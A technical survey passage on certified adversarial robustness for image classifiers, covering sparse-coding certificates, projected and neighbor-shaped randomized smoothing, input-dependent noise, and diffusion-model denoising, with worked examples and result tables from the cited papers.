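For example, if τ_s = 0.1, ρ = 0.3, c = 2 and η_s = 0.36, the two terms are 0.05 and 0.12, so the certified radius is 0.05. The sharper condition on the gap would raise it to 0.1. One can compute the radius for every s and keep the largest.

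Computing η_s exactly is intractable in general, so Sulam and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, the largest total correlation between one element and any s − 1 others. A cruder bound is (s − 1)μ, where μ is the highest correlation between any two elements. Even for their artificial dictionary with μ = 0.054, this bound is below 1 only for s up to 19, so it gives no guarantee for larger s.

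Earlier proofs assumed that some dictionary generates each input from a few elements, which can rarely be checked for real data. The encoder gap replaces this assumption and can be computed for each image. Sulam and colleagues found positive gaps on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 with learned dictionaries. Increasing κ or s increases the gap, but a larger κ also gives a coarser description of the image, and a larger s increases η_s. The gap cannot exceed κ, so no certified radius can exceed κ/2.

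They also show that inputs with a truly sparse description have a gap. Suppose an input is a sum of k dictionary elements plus noise of length at most ν. For a small enough k and κ = 4ν, their appendix gives a gap of at least ν(4 − 7.5μ), but the derivation omits the noise in the residual and a factor of k. Including both changes the bound to ν(3 − 7.5kμ). For k = 3 and μ = 0.054, this lowers the guaranteed gap from 3.6ν to 1.8ν.

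### Results and the bound for new images

On artificial data with a dictionary of 120 elements in 100 dimensions, gradient attacks within the certified radius changed no labels, as the theorem guarantees. Somewhat larger perturbations also left the labels unchanged, so the certificate is loose.

On MNIST, Sulam and colleagues trained dictionaries of 256 elements with κ = 0.2 and κ = 0.3, and tested them on 200 digits. They describe the certified accuracy as comparable to that of randomized smoothing. Their certificate is deterministic and takes almost no time to compute. A single model provides the radii for all images, whereas smoothing defines a different classifier for each noise level. The radii are small, however. They cannot exceed κ/2, which is 0.1 or 0.15 here, while the theory allows inputs of length up to 1.

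Their other main theorem concerns images that the model has not seen. It bounds the difference between the average loss under attack on m training samples and on the whole distribution, provided that every training sample has an encoder gap greater than 2ν. The main term is of the order of

√( (n + 1)·p·log m / m ),

where n is the ambient dimension and p is the number of dictionary elements. The strength of the attack appears only in a smaller term proportional to (1 + ν)²/m. Making the adversary stronger therefore hardly affects the bound, as long as the gaps remain large enough.

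The theorem guarantees nothing about the MNIST model on new digits, because the training set is far too small. With 784 pixels, 256 elements and 60,000 training images, the first term of the bound is above 6, while the loss lies between 0 and 1. Bringing that term down to 1 would take more than three million images. The theorem still describes how the error shrinks with more data. The certificate for an individual digit does not depend on the theorem.

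### Neurons that stay inactive

Ordinary neural networks also describe inputs sparsely. The most common type of neuron, the ReLU, computes ⟨w, t⟩ + b from its input t and outputs zero if the result is negative. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) extends the sparse-coding argument to networks of these neurons and shows that the 2020 certificate is a special case of its theorem.

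An inactive neuron cannot switch on unless its input moves by at least |⟨w, t⟩ + b|/‖w‖. In each layer, one selects some of the inactive neurons that are farthest from switching on. Deleting them does not change the output as long as the attack is too small to switch any of them on. The product of the layer bounds for the smaller network that remains is no larger than for the full network, and often smaller. The certified radius is either the attack length at which a deleted neuron might switch on or the margin divided by twice the smaller network's Lipschitz bound, whichever is smaller.

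Suppose a layer has two neurons, which multiply separate coordinates by 1 and by 3, and the label cannot change while the layer's output moves by less than 0.6. The full layer has a Lipschitz constant of 3, which gives a radius of 0.2. If the second neuron is inactive and the input must move by 0.3 to activate it, deleting it lowers the constant to 1 and raises the radius to 0.3, the distance within which the neuron stays inactive. If a movement of only 0.01 could activate the neuron, it would be better to keep it, because deleting it would reduce the radius from 0.2 to 0.01.

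The number of possible selections grows exponentially with the number of layers. Muthukumar and Sulam avoid trying them all by searching over the radius. For each candidate radius, their algorithm finds the largest set of neurons guaranteed to stay inactive and checks whether the margin is sufficient. They prove that, for ReLU networks, if a radius fails this check, no other selection could certify it.

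Their printed formula for networks divides each neuron's switching distance by one extra layer bound, which makes the radius too small if that bound is above 1 and too large if it is below 1. Their general lemma on combining layers has the right divisor.

In a two-layer network trained on MNIST, at most half of the neurons in each layer were active for any test image, and deleting the inactive neurons typically reduced the Lipschitz bound by a factor of two to three. This reduction is useful but modest compared with the factor of about 40 that Tsuzuku and colleagues found between the product bound and the steepest gradient. Muthukumar and Sulam tested only fully connected networks, on MNIST and SVHN. Like the bound for sparse coding, their bound for new images gives no information when the network has many more weights than there are training images.

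Other work on sparsity in networks is mostly experimental. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025), which builds dictionaries into convolutional networks, cites earlier reports that sparse codes withstand random corruption.

### Sparse directions

The dictionary elements themselves can also be sparse, each involving only a few pixels. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compares ordinary principal components, which usually involve every pixel, with sparse ones. It gives exact certificates for a linear classifier applied to the components.

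The benefit is clearest when an adversary may change every pixel value by up to ε. If a classifier's score is the inner product of the image with a vector u, the adversary can change it by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of u's entries. For a u of length 1, this sum is 32 if u is spread evenly over 1,024 pixels and 4 if it is spread evenly over 16, so the same margin certifies an ε eight times as large in the second case. If the change is instead limited in Euclidean length, both vectors give the same certified radius, because only the length of u matters.

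## Removing or reshaping noise according to the directions in which data vary

Most of the variation in a set of photographs lies along a small share of directions in pixel space. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) report in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* that 620 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 principal components account for 99% of the variance. A defender can remove the remaining components from every input before classifying it, or add smoothing noise only along the directions in which similar images differ. The resulting certificates cover very large changes in some directions, but the smallest change that fools the classifier may be no larger than before.

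### Projection onto a subspace

A projected classifier uses a matrix U whose m columns are perpendicular unit vectors in the n-dimensional pixel space. The m numbers Uᵀx describe the part of an image x that lies in the subspace spanned by these vectors. The projected classifier applies a classifier h to these numbers and ignores the rest of the image.

If a change δ is orthogonal to the subspace, then Uᵀδ = 0, so adding δ never alters the label, however long δ is. More generally, suppose h has a certificate of radius R at Uᵀx. The projected classifier then keeps its label for every δ with

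‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R.

These changes form a cylinder. Its cross-section is an m-dimensional ball of radius R, and it extends without limit in the other n − m directions.

The part of δ outside the subspace does not affect the label, so an adversary can drop it and make the change shorter. The shortest change that alters the label therefore lies inside the subspace, and it has the same length as the shortest change to h's input that alters h's output.

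Whether this helps depends on the original classifier. Suppose all images lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, and a classifier assigns labels by the sign of x₁ + 10x₂. At the image (1, 0), a change of length 0.1 almost straight down flips the label. After projection onto the axis, only the sign of x₁ matters, so an adversary needs a change of length 1. If the original classifier had already used the sign of x₁, projection would not have made it more robust.

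### Smoothing inside a subspace

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) combine projection with randomized smoothing in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of n directions has length about σ√n, but the part inside an m-dimensional subspace has length about σ√m. They argue that if the image lies almost entirely in the subspace, σ can be √(n/m) times as large before the noise overwhelms the image. The standard certificate still applies because the projection can be treated as the first layer of the base classifier. For a given vote share, a larger σ gives a larger certified radius in every direction.

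This argument overstates the possible gain. Two classes are hard to tell apart because of the noise along the line between them, which has standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions. Suppose each class is a single image, and the two images are a distance D apart. The best classifier gives the correct class a vote share of Φ(D/(2σ)), so the certified radius is D/2 for every σ, with or without projection. Projection can help only by removing noise that a real network does not remove itself.

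The experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this view. Awasthi and colleagues kept 200 of the 1,024 principal components of each color channel, so the length argument would allow 2.3 times as much noise as the earlier method they compared against, which combined smoothing and adversarial training. They got the best results with half that factor, or only 1.13 times as much noise. Even so, when certified accuracy at radius 1.0 had to be at least 35%, their method classified about 65% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 50% for the earlier method. The earlier method was better at very small radii, since projection loses some detail.

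### Limits on the largest change

Many attacks limit the largest change to any single coordinate to some ε. Such a change can have a length of ε√n, so a Euclidean radius of R guarantees robustness only up to ε = R/√n, which is R/55.4 for CIFAR-10. With projection, only the part of the change inside the subspace counts. Let Π = UUᵀ be the projection matrix, and let ‖Π‖∞→2 be the greatest length that Πz can have when every coordinate of z lies between −1 and 1. Changing each coordinate by up to ε then moves the projected image by at most ε‖Π‖∞→2, so the label cannot change as long as

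ε < R / ‖Π‖∞→2.

This norm can be large even when the subspace has low dimension. Constant images, in which all pixel values are equal, form a one-dimensional subspace. The vector z with every coordinate equal to 1 is a constant image, so projection onto this subspace leaves it unchanged, with length √n. If an adversary brightens every pixel by ε, the projection removes none of that perturbation. Projection onto a single pixel also keeps only one dimension, but its norm is 1.

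In general, the norm equals the largest sum of the absolute values of the entries of any unit vector in the subspace. For an m-dimensional subspace, it lies between √m and √n, and it is small only if every vector in the subspace is fairly sparse.

Overall brightness is one of the main ways in which photographs differ, so a subspace that describes their pixels well will have a large norm. Awasthi and colleagues therefore use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes each color channel as a weighted sum of wave patterns. A constant image has a single nonzero coefficient in this description. Their certificates limit the largest change to any coefficient.

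Computing the norm exactly is NP-hard, but an upper bound is enough for a certificate. The algorithm gives each coordinate i a positive weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to n. Every permitted z satisfies Σαᵢzᵢ² ≤ n, so ‖Πz‖² is at most n times the largest possible ratio of ‖Πz‖² to Σαᵢzᵢ². This maximum ratio is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which a computer can find quickly. Equal weights give the useless bound √n, so the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower it. Stopping early still gives a valid bound, because every choice of weights does. The best choice gives a bound at most 1.25 times the true norm.

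Awasthi and colleagues looked for subspaces with a small norm that still reproduce the images well. With 200 dimensions per color channel, they bounded the norm at 30.2 for CIFAR-10 and 30.0 for CIFAR-100, compared with 55.4 without projection. The same Euclidean radius therefore certifies a change per coefficient 1.8 times as large. This guarantee does not carry over to a limit on the change per pixel, because brightening every pixel of one channel by only 0.01 changes one DCT coefficient by 0.32.

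### Projected smoothing and certified volume

Pfrommer and colleagues smooth in the same way but certify the whole cylinder instead of only the ball inside it. They compute principal components from a random subset of the training images and keep the first m as the columns of a matrix U. For each input x, they add Gaussian noise to the m numbers Uᵀx many times, turn each noisy list back into an image, and take a majority vote of the network's labels. The standard theorem gives a radius R for the m numbers, and therefore a cylinder in pixel space. The proof works for any fixed U, whether or not the images lie near the subspace its columns span.

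They compare certified regions by their volume inside the cube of valid images. The exact volume of a cylinder inside a cube is hard to compute, so they prove a lower bound. Let pixel values run from −1/2 to 1/2. Among all points that differ from x only outside the subspace, find the one whose largest absolute pixel value is smallest, and call that value t. If V(R) is the volume of an m-dimensional ball of radius R, the certified volume is at least

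V(R) · (1 − 2R − 2t)ⁿ⁻ᵐ,

as long as R is at most 1/2 − t. The second factor relies on a theorem that Jeffrey Vaaler proved in 1979: if a cube has sides of length 1, every flat slice through its center has a volume of at least 1, measured in the slice's own dimension.

The table gives the accuracy on unaltered images and the median certified volume for correctly classified images.

| Dataset | Method | Directions kept | Accuracy | Median volume |
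|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Projected smoothing | 450 | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard smoothing | 3,072 | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ |
| SVHN | Projected smoothing | 150 | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |
| SVHN | Standard smoothing | 3,072 | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |

On CIFAR-10, projection multiplies the certified volume by 10¹²⁰². But Pfrommer and colleagues found that the radius R was about the same as for standard smoothing, so the shortest change that leaves the certified region is about as long as before. Similarly, making a rectangle ten times as long multiplies its area by ten, but its long sides stay as close to the center as before. Volume also exaggerates differences in high dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, a factor of 10¹²⁰² is an average stretch of only about 2.5 per direction.

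The reported volumes hardly depend on R. A large R makes the second factor of the bound tiny, so Pfrommer and colleagues replace R with m(1 − 2t)/(2n) whenever R exceeds that value. With m = 450 and t = 0.4, which they call a typical value for photographs, this replacement radius is 0.015. The bound is then about 10⁻³¹⁶⁰, close to the reported median. An image with a certified radius of 0.02 would get the same volume as one with a radius of 0.5, so the volume mostly reflects how many directions the classifier discards.

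The choice of directions matters. Keeping 450 principal components generally gave better certificates than keeping 1,500 random directions, because random directions reproduce the images poorly.

### Attacks in low-variance directions

The added volume is useful if attacks can exploit the discarded directions, and Pfrommer and colleagues show that they can. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network using only changes orthogonal to the components that account for 99% of the variance. This attack needed a limit on the change to each pixel value about four times as large to succeed as often as an unrestricted one. It was far more successful than random changes of the same size, and people could still easily recognize the altered images. A projected classifier is immune to such attacks because it discards the directions they use.

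Another experiment compared smoothed classifiers with and without projection. The adversary could change each pixel value by up to a set number of its 255 levels, but the experiment also capped the Euclidean length of the change along high-variance directions. When this cap was zero, the projected classifier kept 79% accuracy at every pixel limit, while the standard smoothed classifier fell from 76% to 59% as the limit rose from 8 levels to 32. When the cap was 1.0, accuracy at the 8-level limit was 35% with projection and 34% without it. Projection thus blocks attacks along low-variance directions but helps little against an adversary who can also use high-variance directions.

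### Noise shaped by an image's neighbors

Different images can vary in different directions, which a single subspace for the whole dataset doesn't account for. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) estimate these directions separately for each image. They want to certify robustness to natural variation, such as a slightly larger lesion in an X-ray, rather than to arbitrary changes.

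For an input x, the method finds its 500 nearest neighbors in the training set and computes their principal components. This gives at most 499 directions uⱼ, with a variance λⱼ along each. The method then adds noise with standard deviation σ√λⱼ along each uⱼ and none in any other direction. With σ = 0.5, the noise has half the neighbors' standard deviation along each uⱼ. The network classifies the noisy copies, and the prediction is decided by majority vote as usual.

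Dividing the coordinate along each uⱼ by √λⱼ, a step called whitening, gives the noise a standard deviation of σ in every direction. The standard theorem then gives a certified ball of radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the vote share of the winning class. Converted back to pixels, the ball becomes an ellipsoid around x that extends R√λⱼ along each uⱼ. If R = 0.6, the ellipsoid extends 3 units in a direction where the neighbors have a standard deviation of 5, and 0.06 units where they have a standard deviation of 0.1.

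Niazi and colleagues also prove that the estimated directions approach those of a smooth manifold as the neighbors become more numerous and closer to x. With a fixed training set, however, using more neighbors means including ones farther from x. On a d-dimensional manifold, the radius that contains k of N training images is proportional to (k/N)^(1/d), so in high dimensions even a small share of the data spans a large radius. At 26 dimensions, the low end of the neighbor-based estimates for ImageNet, the radius that contains 500 of 200,000 training images is about 79% of the whole dataset's radius. The 500 neighbors may therefore describe the whole dataset more than the surroundings of x. This affects how natural the certified changes are, but the whitening argument holds for any directions and variances.

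The table compares standard smoothing with shaped noise at the same σ. Each cell gives the percentage of inputs (pixels for segmentation) that are correctly classified and certified, with standard smoothing first.

| Task | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile or no smile (CelebA faces) | 93 / 92 | 72 / 92 | 45 / 92 | 45 / 86 |
| Labeling the parts of a face (CelebAMask-HQ) | 94.3 / 95.1 | 90.5 / 94.0 | 26.9 / 84.3 | 27.0 / 67.8 |
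| ImageNet classes from concept features | 67.1 / 68.1 | 45.8 / 68.6 | 0 / 63.8 | 0 / 47.2 |

The ImageNet experiment adds noise to features that a pretrained network computes, each representing a recognizable concept, so its certificates do not cover changes to pixels.

### What the comparison measures

Several features of the experiments contribute to how large the differences at σ = 0.5 look. The results for faces come from only 100 test images, and for classification any positive certified radius counts. Each vote uses 100 noisy copies, so even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most about 1.5σ, measured in whitened units for the shaped noise. At σ = 0.5 that limit is about 0.75, and the average whitened radius on CelebA was 0.68.

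At this noise level, the classifier produced by standard smoothing labels every face "no smile", which is correct for 45 of the 100, so its 45% does not measure partial robustness. Niazi and colleagues did not retrain the networks for smoothing, whereas Cohen and colleagues train their base classifiers on noisy images because ordinary networks classify such images poorly. Training on noise would probably have helped standard smoothing most, because its noise looks least like natural variation.

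The same σ also produces very different amounts of noise. At σ = 0.5 on a CelebA image, standard noise has a length of about 194 and shaped noise about 30. To separate the effects, Niazi and colleagues ran two controls with the same noise length as their method. One spreads the noise evenly over all directions, and the other only over the directions found from the neighbors.

| Noise on CelebA | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
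|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45% | 45% |
| Same length as shaped noise, all directions | 80% | 47% |
| Same length, neighbor directions only | 89% | 82% |
| Shaped noise | 91% | 86% |

At σ = 0.5, using less noise accounts for 35 of the 46 percentage points gained. Restricting the noise to the neighbor directions adds 9 points, and matching it to the variance in each direction adds 2, which is two images. At σ = 1.0, restricting the noise to the neighbor directions accounts for most of the gain.

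The methods also certify different changes. CelebA images have 150,528 pixel values here, but the ellipsoid extends in at most 499 directions and has no thickness in the remaining 150,000 or so. A change to a single pixel will almost always have some component in those remaining directions, so the certificate does not cover it. The projected classifier of Pfrommer and colleagues removes such components, but the network of Niazi and colleagues still receives them.

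The control spreads noise evenly at σ = 0.5, which gives each pixel value noise with a standard deviation of 0.078. It can therefore certify a radius of up to 0.12 in every direction, including any an adversary might choose. Shaped noise certifies changes with a root-mean-square length of about 1.8 along the neighbor directions, but gives up any guarantee outside them.

The method depends on Euclidean distance to find similar images. Niazi and colleagues say this distance suits CelebA and some learned features better than raw photographs, in which an object may appear anywhere. Certifying one face with 500 neighbors took from about 20 seconds to over four minutes, mainly because the neighbor search time varied.

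### Noise that differs between inputs

The certificate of Niazi and colleagues applies only if the noise shape computed at x stays fixed while the input moves within the ellipsoid. A deployed system that receives an altered image x′ would find the neighbors of x′ and compute a new noise shape from them. Each noise shape defines a different smoothed classifier, so the certificate computed at x does not apply to the classifier used at x′.

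*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) points out that a smoothing certificate requires the same noise distribution for the clean and the altered input, and argues for choosing the noise based on the clean input. This satisfies the theorem, but a system under attack has only the altered input and cannot recover the clean image's noise shape. The certificate can still be useful for studying how a network behaves near a known image, since it guarantees that the vote with that image's noise shape stays the same throughout the ellipsoid.

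The problem is serious even when only the amount of noise varies, as Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) show in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have almost the same length, so a base classifier can respond differently to slightly different noise levels. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise has a length of about 27.7 when σ = 0.5 and about 26.1 when σ = 0.47. Suppose a classifier labels points farther than 27 from x "cat" and closer points "dog". It then labels about 98% of the noisy copies of x "cat" when σ = 0.5, but over 99% of the noisy copies of the same point x "dog" when σ = 0.47.

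Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a limit on how much the noise may vary. If the winning class has vote share p at noise level σ₀, the vote share alone cannot certify any altered input with a lower noise level σ₁ when

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−log(1 − p)/n)).

For p = 0.999, a slightly sharper version of the bound requires a ratio of at least 0.908 on MNIST, 0.953 on CIFAR-10 and 0.994 on ImageNet. These minimums apply even when the altered input is extremely close to x. At larger distances, the noise levels must be even closer to each other.

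Several earlier methods, including ANCER, ignored this restriction. ANCER optimizes an ellipsoid for each test image. Its developers later added a memory that records the regions certified for previous inputs and keeps new ones consistent with them, but the label of an image can then depend on which images came before it. Pfrommer and colleagues left out the memory and used the resulting invalid volumes as an optimistic baseline. Projected smoothing still certified 10⁷⁰⁶ times as much volume as this baseline on CIFAR-10. It satisfies the restriction because it uses the same subspace and noise for every input.

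### Sound ways to vary the noise

Noise that varies between inputs can still give a valid certificate if it changes slowly enough. Súkeník and colleagues require that log σ change by at most r per unit of distance. If the noise level at x is σ₀, then at distance a from x it lies between σ₀e⁻ʳᵃ and σ₀eʳᵃ, and they prove that checking these two extremes is enough. They add more noise to images far from their 20 nearest training images, reasoning that isolated images tend to lie farther from the decision boundary. With r = 0.01, however, the noise level can change by only about 1% over a distance of 1.

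On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, this design did better than constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because it allowed larger maximum radii, but it generally did worse at σ = 0.5. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) concludes that it did not notably improve certified accuracy. Súkeník and colleagues suspect that Euclidean distances between photographs poorly predict each photograph's distance from the decision boundary.

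*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level vary more freely by also certifying the choice of level. One smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list, with a certified radius R₁ within which its choice cannot change. A second smoothed classifier uses the chosen σ to label the image, with a certified radius R₂. Within R₁ the system behaves like ordinary smoothing with a constant σ, so the label is certified not to change within the smaller of the two radii. The limit found by Súkeník and colleagues does not apply, because the noise level is the same throughout the certified region. Both radii are estimated from random samples, so the probability that the combined certificate is wrong is at most the sum of the two error probabilities.

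On CIFAR-10, this method's certified accuracy was higher than that of earlier input-dependent methods, in relative terms, by 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at radius 0.75 and 15.7% at radius 1.0. It needed about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

The same approach could in principle give manifold smoothing a sound certificate. A system could store a fixed list of noise shapes, one for each group of similar images, and use a smoothed classifier to choose among them. The certificate would then cover the part of the ellipsoid within the radius where that choice is certified not to change. Since that radius is the same in all directions, it might cut the ellipsoid short along its longest axes, which shaped noise is meant to provide.

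## Using a generative model of natural images

Subspaces and nearest neighbors describe natural images only roughly. Diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise, describe them well enough to produce convincing photographs. A guarantee can use a generative model in three ways: to clean noisy copies of an image before a classifier votes on them, to judge which class best explains an image, or to define the changes that the guarantee covers.

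### Denoising before the vote

Randomized smoothing usually relies on a base classifier trained on noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) instead puts a pretrained diffusion model in front of a pretrained classifier, without retraining either.

The two methods scale their noise differently, so one has to match them. Smoothing turns an image x into x + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. At step t, a diffusion model expects √α_t·x + √(1 − α_t)·ε, where α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. Multiplying the smoothed copy by √α_t gives this form if

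σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1, which doubles every distance. Noise of σ = 0.5 on the usual scale therefore becomes 1.0, which matches the diffusion step where α_t = 0.5. The diffusion model estimates the clean image in one pass, and the classifier labels the estimate. A vote over 10,000 noisy copies on ImageNet, or 100,000 on CIFAR-10, then gives the usual certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

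The smoothing theorem holds for every base classifier, including one that begins with a denoiser, so a poor diffusion model lowers accuracy without invalidating any certificate.

On ImageNet, this method reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. Training on many noise levels seems to be part of the reason. When Carlini and colleagues trained a denoiser only on noise with σ = 0.5, a classifier labeled 60.1% of the denoised CIFAR-10 images correctly at that noise level. With a standard diffusion model, it labeled 72.3% correctly.

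The pretrained classifiers had also learned from extra images, but this mattered less. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained without extra images and then fine-tuned on denoised ones reached 63.8% at radius 0.5, compared with 63.0% for the pretrained classifier without fine-tuning.

Accuracy falls when the diffusion model misjudges the noise. If its estimate of the noise is ε̂, the denoised image is x + σ(ε − ε̂), so the same error in ε̂ distorts the image more at higher noise levels. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the classifier to handle these errors, using noise adjusted in the direction that makes the denoised image hardest to classify. In a test on 100 ImageNet images, this raised certified accuracy at radius 3.0 to 29%, compared with 22% after ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of only seven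 images.

Denoising can also hurt at small radii. On MNIST at radius 0.5, Hedayatnia and colleagues' best model reached 94.6%, while a method that trains directly on noisy digits reached 98.2%. At radius 1.25, denoising did better, reaching 92.0% against 88.3%.

### Drawing several clean images

Many clean images could have produced the same noisy copy v. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of each candidate x is proportional to

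p(x) · exp(−‖x − v‖²/(2σ²)),

where p is the density of natural images. A good candidate is therefore both a plausible image and close to v. One-pass denoising estimates the average of all the candidates, which is blurry. Running the diffusion model step by step draws one candidate at random, which is sharp but may show the wrong object. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better on the blurry averages.

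*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) draws 40 candidates for each noisy copy, labels them all, and counts the majority label as that copy's vote. If the diffusion model and the classifier were perfect, the share of candidates with each label would approximate the probability of that label given the noisy copy. The majority label would then usually be the most probable one, and always choosing the most probable label gives a base classifier the highest possible accuracy on noisy copies.

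Voting among a copy's candidates raises accuracy if most of them have the right label and lowers it if most don't. If 60% of the candidates are right, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, but if 40% are, it is right only 32% of the time. This may explain a result in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), where using five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy on ImageNet but lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

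Xiao and colleagues also analyze an idealized purifier that always returns the single most probable candidate. For two images a distance D apart with densities p₀ and p₁, the boundary between them lies at a distance of

D/2 + σ²·log(p₀/p₁)/D

from the first image. If D = 4, σ = 1 and the first image is 7.4 times as probable, the boundary is 2.5 from it and 1.5 from the other. Images in dense regions therefore tend to have larger robust regions.

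This formula does not guarantee a positive radius. Suppose D = 20, σ = 0.5, and the log density is 1,000 higher at the second image than at the first, a difference of only about 0.33 per pixel value on CIFAR-10. The boundary then lies 2.5 beyond the first image, so the purifier replaces even the unaltered first image with the second. Nobody can compute these regions for photographs, and Xiao and colleagues derive their certificates from smoothing instead.

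### Accuracy and cost

Drawing 40 candidates in ten steps each takes 400 passes through the diffusion model for every noisy copy. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) avoid these passes by training one network to classify noisy images directly. They train it to produce similar features for the same image at neighboring noise levels, then fine-tune it on labels. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 10,000 noisy copies took 6 seconds. The method of Carlini and colleagues took almost 4 minutes on the same hardware, and DensePure took 52 minutes with only five candidates per copy.

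The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent. Each figure comes from the noise level that did best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a row.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
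| Lei and colleagues, largest network | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

DensePure, from 2022, still has the highest figures at three of the five radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues lead at the other two, but by margins that are small for a test on 100 images.

Comparisons between papers are unreliable here. Xiao and colleagues reran Carlini and colleagues' method with the same diffusion model and classifier and got 47.0% at radius 1.5, nine points above the published figure. Lei and colleagues report beating diffusion methods at every radius, but they ran Carlini and colleagues' method with a classifier that has 81% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, while the original classifier had 89%. Carlini and colleagues' published figures are higher than those of Lei and colleagues at radii 0.5 and 1.0. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023),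 in *DiffSmooth*, report 53.0% at radius 1.5 for another diffusion method, but Lei and colleagues got at most 28.2% when they reran it.

The number of noisy copies also affects the results at large radii. With σ = 1, a radius of 3 requires a vote share of at least 99.87%. Proving this at the usual confidence with 10,000 votes allows at most three votes for other classes. With 100,000 votes, as in most earlier work, it allows about 100, a share more than three times as large. This probably explains part of Carlini and colleagues' low figure at radius 3, although they suspect that the diffusion model also generates details of the wrong class when the noise is strong.

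### Classifying with the diffusion model itself

Some diffusion models accept a class as an extra input and can therefore be used as classifiers. Such a classifier adds noise to an image, uses the model to remove the noise with "cat" as the class input, and measures how far the result is from the original. It repeats this for every other class. If the image shows a cat, the error should be smallest when the class input is "cat".

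Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, prove that such a classifier cannot change its answer quickly. Let h(v, σ_t, y) be the model's estimate of the clean image, given a noisy image v, noise level σ_t and class y. The score of class y is

−(1/(nT)) · Σ w_t · E‖h(x + σ_tε, σ_t, y) − x‖²,

where n is the ambient dimension, the sum runs over T noise levels with weights w_t, and E denotes the average over the noise. Up to scaling and a constant, the score is a lower bound on the log-probability of the image given the class. The classifier converts the scores into class probabilities, treating all classes as equally common.

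Expanding the square gives ‖x‖², the average of ‖h‖², and −2 times the inner product of x with the average of h. The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels. The other two contain averages over Gaussian noise. As in randomized smoothing, these averages change slowly with x even if the network h changes abruptly. The proof requires only that h returns pixel values between 0 and 1, so a badly trained model still yields a valid bound.

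By their theorem, each class probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most

L = (1/(2√2)) · (√(2/π) + 2/√n) · (1/T) · Σ w_t/σ_t.

The gap between the two highest probabilities, p₁ and p₂, can therefore shrink by at most 2L per unit of change, which gives a certified radius of (p₁ − p₂)/(2L). Since the gap cannot exceed 1, no radius can exceed 0.39 with their weights. The average radius was 0.156, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.4.

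These radii are small because the bound assumes the steepest possible slope everywhere. To get larger ones, Chen and colleagues apply randomized smoothing, which requires the diffusion classifier to label noisy copies. Their best version first denoises a noisy copy without assuming a class. It then adds more noise, denoises again assuming each class in turn, and picks the class whose results are closest to the first estimate.

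On CIFAR-10, this gives the best results at the two smallest radii. The table again shows certified accuracy in percent.

| Method | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, no fine-tuning | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

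Chen and colleagues used no extra training images and only 10,000 noisy copies per image, a tenth as many as Xiao and colleagues. But each copy needs 1,000 comparisons for each of the ten classes, or about 100 million passes through the model per image, compared with 40 million for DensePure. (The paper's own counts are ten times too high for both methods.)

The amount of computation grows with the number of classes, which is a problem for ImageNet because it has 1,000. Chen and colleagues save time by using the same noise for every class, which makes the comparison between classes less random, and by ruling out unlikely classes early. On ImageNet images at 64 by 64 pixels, they reached a certified accuracy of 38.3% at radius 0.5 and 32.8% at radius 1.0.

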